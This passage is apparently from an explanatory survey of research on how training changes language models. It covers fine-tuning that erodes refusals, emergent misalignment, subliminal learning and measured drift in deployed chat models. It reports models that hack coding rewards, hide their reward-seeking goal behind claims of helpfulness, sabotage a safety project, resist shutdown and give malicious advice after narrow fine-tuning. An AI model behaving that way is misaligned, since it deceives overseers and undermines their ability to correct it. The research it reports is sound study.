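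They also fine-tuned a language model with 135 million weights to summarise news articles. In each round, they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model's performance rose over the first rounds and then levelled off, whereas it stayed near its starting point when they didn't filter the summaries. This verifier had access to the correct answers, which aren't available for many real tasks.

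Selection can also reduce variety, even if every example it keeps is good. Suppose a model writes formal and casual replies equally often, and a judge accepts 80% of the formal ones and 60% of the casual ones. If the developer trains only on accepted replies, each round multiplies the odds of a formal reply by 4/3. After ten rounds, 95% of replies are formal. Yi and colleagues describe an earlier proof of a general version of this result, in which repeated selection by a reward leaves only the outputs with the highest reward. So a developer who filters generated text needs to check the range of a model's replies as well as their average quality.

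### When a loop keeps a bias from growing

Taori and Hashimoto asked when a model can train on its own output without exaggerating the biases in its data. In a set of photos of healthcare workers, for example, two-thirds might be nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label labels everyone a nurse. If those labels enter the next training set, the share of nurses rises above two-thirds. A model that picks labels at random according to their probabilities gets fewer individual labels right, 56% against 67%, but it labels two-thirds of the people nurses, so the share stays the same.

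The condition is that the model's outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data. Taori and Hashimoto call this consistent calibration. If the gap is never more than δ, and each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total bias added by the loop is at most

δ(m + k)/m

If the loop has settled with the model's bias b above the true level, a share k/(m + k) of the data carries this extra bias. The model adds up to δ more, so b = δ + bk/(m + k). Solving for b gives the formula, b = δ(m + k)/m. The loop can therefore at most double the gap if half the new labels come from people, and multiply it by at most five if a fifth do. With no human labels, there is no limit on how much the gap can grow.

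The researchers tested the condition in three settings. In the first, half of the pictures in an image dataset showed dogs, and the model labelled close to half as dogs from the start. Even when the model supplied 80% of new labels, that share rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. In the second, the dataset showed activities such as cooking, and about 70% of the people in the selected categories were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in those categories as women, a gap of about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In categories where most people were men, the share labelled as men rose.

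The third test used GPT-2 to complete sentences and compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which picks tokens according to their probabilities after excluding the least likely ones. The researchers counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, so a loop can also weaken an unwanted trait. Training the model until it had almost memorised its data cut the final beam search average to 0.8 quotation marks, but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

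These results assume that the model doesn't affect which pictures people take or which sentences they start, and that people add its outputs to the data without selecting among them. The second assumption fails when users of chat products publish only the replies they like. Reinforcement learning also makes the calibration condition hard to meet, because it favours high-scoring replies over common ones. The spread of creature words in ChatGPT, covered later, began with a habit that reinforcement learning rewarded.

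## From 2023: small training sets with broad effects

Model collapse builds up over many rounds of training, but one short round of fine-tuning can change how a model responds to requests that the new data doesn't cover. Researchers first studied this closely in chat models' refusals of harmful requests, and later found that narrow training can alter much more of a model's behaviour.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

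Companies often fine-tune a general chat model for their own purposes, such as tutoring. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues tested how this affects refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a response was rated 5, the most harmful.

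| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada (2025) repeated the test with two small open models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Training on Alpaca or Dolly made the models more harmful in every case, though how much depended partly on the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, one model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending only on the seed. Training a model on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage, so most of the harm came from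 the unfamiliar answers rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The effect also depends on the model and the data. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca. The same mathematics data reduced refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B from 95.5% to 81.0%. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%, so it mostly became less likely to refuse any request, and it distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses from school mathematics in two other models, though smaller than those from openly harmful data.

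Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the cause inside the network. In their worst case, 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples whose updates conflicted little with safety training did about as much damage as those with high conflict, which counts against an earlier explanation that a few unusual, high-conflict examples were responsible. The researchers also measured the signals for refusing and complying at each layer. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. As with the addition network of 1989, training had changed the model's behaviour more than it had changed what the model had already learned.

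### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly or which historical figures to invite to dinner, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice, lied or praised Nazis, none of which appeared in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

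*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers at about 20%, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Rates in other models vary widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of 40% in open models that another team had trained on bad advice, some with as few as 14 billion weights. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 4.5% in Olmo-3.1-32B after training on bad medical advice.

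Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, and neither caused broad misalignment. One paired the same coding requests with secure answers. The other kept the original insecure answers but changed the requests so that users said they needed insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Because this second dataset contained the same insecure code as the original, the code alone can't explain the misalignment. Only the requests differed, and the request determines whether a helpful assistant could have written the code.

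At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues got similar results with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, so the effect doesn't depend on copying another model's answers.

The effect is real but sensitive to details. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. These format changes cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that minor properties of the training data, such as response length, strongly affected the results.

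### When training rewards cheating

Many developers reward assistants for passing automatic tests, though few would deliberately train one on insecure code. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

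The cheating led to wider misconduct. Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, described some of the results in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. When a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes reasoned privately that its goal was to get as much reward as possible, then replied that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

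According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat requests eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the later tests didn't include that statement. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Inoculation prompting was less effective when the researchers added the statement to finished transcripts and then used them for supervised fine-tuning.

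OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It then deceived users and undermined oversight more often, but gave no malicious answers to their 44 standard questions. Reward hacking can therefore lead to other misconduct without producing the openly malicious answers that the first studies looked for.

### Why narrow training spreads

Evans favours an explanation based on characters, or personas. During pretraining, a language model learns to write as many kinds of people would. Post-training makes the model respond as a helpful assistant, but further training can shift it towards another character that better fits the new data.

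The formula for hidden sources given earlier, P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x), shows how this could work if c stands for the character. Suppose a model starts with these probabilities:

- 98.99% for a helpful assistant, who writes insecure code without warning 1% of the time;
- 1% for a generally malicious character, who always does so;
- 0.01% for a narrow saboteur, who always does so but is helpful in everything else.

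Each insecure answer makes the two bad characters 100 times more likely relative to the helpful one. After two such answers, an ideal learner gives the malicious character a probability of about 98% and the other two about 1% each. More examples don't change the odds between the malicious character and the narrow saboteur, because both predict the code equally well. The saboteur stays 100 times less likely because such people were rarer in the pretraining text.

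If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, all three characters provide it, so the answer is no evidence of which one wrote it and the probabilities stay the same. Permission to hack a reward has the same effect. A real network learns far more gradually, and GPT-4o gave normal answers most of the time even after 6,000 examples. But the calculation shows why identical answers can have different effects.

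Several experiments support the idea of characters. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. One feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They had selected features that had these effects, so the effects are weaker evidence than the kind of text that activated the features. Some reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their private reasoning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

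Evans described an experiment in which the training data contained no bad behaviour. His group trained a model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as favourite music, that together fit Adolf Hitler. Any single answer in the data would have passed a safety filter. After training, the model gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. This is hard to explain without something like a character that links the facts to the politics.

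Another explanation is that behaving badly in general is a simpler solution for a network than behaving badly only when writing code. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo's group in which fine-tuning produced the broad solution by default, although a narrow one also existed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. No run fit the training data as well while staying clearly better behaved elsewhere. The simplicity explanation is compatible with the persona explanation, because a common character may also be easier for the network to represent than a strange one.

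Li and colleagues argue against a single evil persona as the explanation. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each test prompt was to its average representation of the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to that average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's response tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts the response to a single prompt less accurately. When they told the original models to be evil, distance had no consistent effect.

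Researchers also tested whether misaligned models share one internal direction, a removable pattern of activity. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised its misalignment to 15.3%.

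These results rule out a single switch that makes every model evil in every context, but they don't rule out explanations based on personas. In the formula, the probability of each character depends on the prompt, so a malicious character can be very likely in contexts similar to the training data and very unlikely elsewhere. The features that different models share then depend on how similar their training data was.

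### How far ordinary data dilutes the effect

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions in training sets of 6,000 answers. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were incorrect. The villain feature was already more active at 5%, although the model gave no malicious answers at that level in their tests.

Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and only slightly higher, 25.0%, with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the same increase in insecure code raised the rate from 31.2% to 43.3%.

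An ideal learner would show a similar pattern, because the prompt reveals its source, as with the legal letters and text messages earlier. Chat examples teach a model how to behave in a chat, but teach it little about how to behave when the prompt looks like code. Dilution works better when good and bad answers follow the same kinds of prompts, because the model can't use the prompt to predict which kind of answer comes next.

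A model can pick up on quite subtle cues. Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to test for this.

Training on good data after the bad data can also reduce misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, its misalignment rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, far below the rate with mixed data. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment on their standard questions. However, *An Emergent Mirage* attributes much of the rapid recovery in its own experiments to differences in response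 length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

Inoculation prompts can also leave cues that trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a system prompt that told it to do so. When they reused that prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's model also trained on its own responses and reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked well for it.

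### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even thorough checks of the training data for bad examples can fail. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to favour cats too. Cloud's team found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

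According to Evans, the effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model. Some simple mathematics shows why. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's new trait change its weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then changes by about g·Δ, where g is the slope of the output with respect to the weights. If the student also starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's output, using squared error and a step size η, its weights change by

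η(g·Δ)g

The dot product of this step with Δ measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals η(g·Δ)², which can't be negative, so a small training step on any prompt moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, but never away.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, where θ₁ is its liking for owls and θ₁ + θ₂ determines the numbers it writes. A teacher and a student both start at (0, 0). Learning to like owls moves the teacher to (1, 0), which raises its number output from 0 to 1. Training the student to match that output raises both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5), so it gets half of the teacher's liking for owls. But a student with a different starting point, (0, 2), must lower its number output from 2 to 1, so it ends at (−0.5, 1.5) and likes owls less than before.

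*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Evans says that similar effects occur in tiny neural networks. The mathematical argument for the effect also doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only small training steps and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a large model. Developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, and the risk is greatest when the two share a base model.

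### Searching for side effects

Some side effects have reached released products. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem discovered only after release. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

Researchers had discovered only a few dozen such datasets, so the team automated the search. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, showing distress and answering as if it were the 19th century. For each, they looked for sets of about 150 questions and answers that would cause the behaviour, look like ordinary training data and contain few clues for a reader to their effect. In one method, a language model repeatedly revised descriptions of datasets, and the software kept the most successful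 versions. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite real examples. Two other methods adapted subliminal learning. The team tested each dataset by fine-tuning a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on it.

The search produced 9,119 candidates. Stronger AI judges that weren't used in the search confirmed the side effect in 6,575 of them, or 72%. One dataset covered everyday topics and contained no hint of distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. These figures show that such datasets are easy to find, but they don't show that most ordinary datasets have side effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers repeated the training.

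The effects often carried over to other models. The team fine-tuned five more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five. That share was 84% for the most predictable datasets but only 53% for the most surprising ones. Some of the surprising effects may therefore depend on quirks of the small model used in the search.

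To test whether people could predict the effects, the team showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked them to pick one of the eight behaviours for each. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

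OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with 86% on the first measure and 57% on the second. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Its score on the second measure is therefore better evidence that AI reviewers can predict side effects from the data. The task was also easier than a real review because the models had a list of eight possible effects to choose from. Without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 missed the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets, even with four guesses for each.

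## From 2023: measuring change in chat models that people use

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers knew exactly what they had changed, but users of a commercial chat model see only its answers, and the developer may update it without explaining how. By the summer of 2023, many people were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered both versions of each model to software developers.

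### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In one test, Chen and colleagues asked the model whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime, and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The AI as Normal Technology essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers, none of which had a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed composite. The essay concludes that the models' guessing habits had changed, and that none of the models could really test for primes.

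Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 random composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Combined with the earlier result on primes, the March figure implies that GPT-4 got about 70% of the composites right. This is compatible with the critics' result, because about 82% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could spot many of these, but not numbers with only large factors.

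The June version labelled nearly 99% of the numbers composite. Its average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, so it wasn't following the instruction to think step by step. The missing steps probably explain most of the drop, since even the March version scored only 59.6% without that instruction.

A similar change appeared in a second mathematics task, which asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short range. Finding them requires repeatedly squaring digits and adding the results. With the instruction to work step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in the June version, which had mostly stopped writing out its work. Without the instruction, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The researchers didn't report whether a different prompt could bring the steps back, so the results show that the model's behaviour changed, but not whether it lost any ability.

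The code results are clearer. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made it invalid as a program. The critics objected that, in the first version of the paper, the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. When the researchers removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct solutions had risen from 52% to 70%.

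A change of habit can still do damage. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code directly, most of that code would have failed, even though the model now wrote better programs. In another test, a new habit helped a program that used GPT-4 to answer questions from Wikipedia. The program gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June, partly because the March version of GPT-4 often ignored the format that the program required.

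### When the users change

Chen and colleagues gave different models the same prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) does roughly the reverse. Its method, LENS, tests how well a model performs when the prompts come from a different time, place or group of users. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. People could use the models for free if they agreed to share their data.

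The researchers created 192 settings. In each, they fine-tuned a model on prompts from one source, such as users in Tokyo, and tested it on prompts from another, such as users in California. The comparison model was the same base model, fine-tuned on the same amount of data from the test source. Both learned to imitate the OpenAI models' replies. For each of 100 new prompts, GPT-4o then picked the better answer or declared a tie. With three base models and 27 training sets, the researchers trained 81 models, not counting the comparison models, and used 57,600 evaluation prompts. The training prompts total 4.68 million, but many are counted repeatedly, since WildChat had only about 479,000 suitable ones.

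The main measure of shift, MAUVE, turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar prompts, and compares how common each group is in the two sets. It uses KL divergence but compares each set with mixtures of both to avoid infinite values. In an even mixture, every group is at least half as common as in either set, so the divergence can't exceed log 2. A score near 1 means the sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means they are very different. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

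| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group (how early people joined and how much they wrote) | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average share of comparisons that the model lost, not a 73% fall in quality. A model whose answers were only slightly worse than its rival's every time would have a loss rate of 100%.

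Changes of region and user group hurt performance far more than the passage of time did, although the user groups differed slightly less than the time periods according to MAUVE. The test design probably explains part of this, because in the time settings the rival trained on all the data up to the test month, including the months the other model had seen. For example, if a model trained on months 0 to 2 and its rival on months 0 to 5, about half of the rival's data came from the same period. The user groups and regions had no such overlap. MAUVE was more informative within a single kind of shift. The model trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on Californian ones, a relatively similar pair with a MAUVE score of 0.54, lost 77% of the time instead of the usual 88%.

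These results apply best to a small model that a company fine-tunes for one group of customers and then offers to another. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights, and each was trained on at most 10,000 prompts from a narrow source. Commercial chat models are much larger and learn from a far wider range of requests, so they probably lose much less when their users change. The 14-billion-weight model did no better than the smaller ones, but 7 to 14 billion is too narrow a range for predicting how a leading model would do.

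### Drift within one conversation

A model's responses can also drift during a single conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a team led by Li found in 2024 that Llama 2 moved noticeably away from an assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a paper partly from Anthropic, looked for this kind of drift inside the network. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and had each character answer 240 questions under five different system prompts. For each character, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes text. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. The assistant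 axis is the difference

v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations over all the characters)

A response's position on the axis is the dot product of its activations with v, so a higher value means the model is closer to its usual assistant role. When the researchers artificially pushed the activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models were more likely to claim to be human or adopt another identity, which is evidence that the axis affects behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it.

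They then had three other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the tested models stayed close to the assistant role throughout. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted far from it. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever AI played the user.

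Some kinds of message had similar effects across conversations:

- Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the model in its role.
- Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away.

The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous response. So the model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written, and it drifted over a long conversation largely because the user kept sending the same kind of message. Drift can therefore reverse. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations,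 it moved back to the assistant range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

A model is more likely to give harmful answers when it is further from the assistant role, but distance doesn't guarantee them. The researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played a role, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the model's distance from the assistant end and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers when it played the demon.

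To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum position τ on the axis. If v has length 1 and h stands for the activations, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position. With τ = 5, a response at position 7 stays the same, because min(2, 0) is 0. A response at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves it to 5. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set τ near the assistant's typical position.

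On 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the model to play a harmful character, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. For drift that arises naturally rather than through deliberate attacks, the evidence is a few simulated conversations that the researchers replayed with the limit in place. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusion of having discovered a new kind of mind, but with the limit it responded cautiously. The researchers tested three models, none of them a leading commercial model or a reasoning model, and didn't test with human users.

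Models can become less assistant-like during long, real coding sessions, which complicates the finding that coding keeps them in their role. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people who use coding agents. They paused the record at several points and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might name Python. An AI judge rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

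Lu and colleagues tracked models while they helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. In the full set of sessions, the change was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly instead of building up. The main judge gave an average gap of 0.165 points, but the size is uncertain because judges from five model families disagreed even about the gap's direction. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points, while GPT-6 had almost none.

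### Telling a real change from noise

Users' complaints alone can't show whether a model has changed, because users' standards change too. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. First-time voters were also harsher than first-time voters had been a year earlier.

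A fixed set of prompts avoids this problem and can be cheap to run. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model finds two next tokens almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model alters which one it favours. The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model, with five such prompts each. In 23 days, they detected lasting changes in eight endpoints. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.52. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to a single token. These methods detect changes but don't show whether users would notice or care about them.

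Chat models also pick tokens at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time. If a tester takes one answer from each of two identical copies, one will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time. With 50 answers from each, the two scores will usually be within 16 percentage points of each other. Chen and colleagues measured this noise in their opinion survey by running the same version of GPT-3.5 twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs and the June version changed 7.0%, compared with a 27% change from March to June.

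In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change passed a statistical test. This method found no changes when they shuffled the version labels at random. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on hard mathematics rose from 45.7% to 53.0%, with a clear improvement on 17% of the problems and a clear decline on 6%.

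Even careful tests with fixed prompts can miss what users experience, because the product includes more than the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a test of whether chatbots would endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave the pseudo-science scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The version for software developers averaged 24.8 both times, so monitoring that version alone would have missed the change. An unannounced edit to the system prompt probably caused it.

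Anthropic has had similar problems. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces worse answers from Claude in August and early September to three infrastructure bugs. At first, the company couldn't distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent complained about its quality for six weeks. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three product changes that didn't affect the version for software developers. Each change reached different users at different times, so their reports didn't match, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

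Developers therefore also need to measure quality on live traffic, the requests that people send through the finished product. The mix of requests also changes, so developers can run a sample of current requests through both the old and the new version. Any consistent difference in quality must then come from the product rather than from a change in what users request.

Separate scores for ability and habit make the results easier to interpret. Xu and Wu scored an instruction-following test both strictly, requiring exactly the right format, and loosely, ignoring small differences such as extra formatting marks. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell 3.9 points and the loose score only 0.04, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting, as with GPT-4's code in 2023.

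A single update can change both a model's habits and its accuracy. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the model's answers to health questions became about 12% shorter. The model's score on those questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length, and it made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures.

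## From 2025: why learning from a model's own outputs reduces forgetting

An update that makes a model briefer can also make it less accurate, as happened with GPT-6 Luna. In 2025, two research groups found that such losses depend heavily on where the new training responses come from. RL on a model's own responses caused much less forgetting than SFT on responses from another source. Later experiments showed that well-tuned SFT can often limit forgetting about as well, so understanding why the results differed matters more than which method is used.

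### SFT and RL on the same tasks

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) compared the two methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model learned one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to find a calculation that reaches a target number. The researchers then tested it on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics, and on two sets of safety prompts.

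For SFT, the models imitated correct answers written by a larger Llama model. For RL, the researchers used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question (here five) and the update favours those that score above the group's average. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The table gives the results for the two largest models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on the other tests.

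| Model and task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
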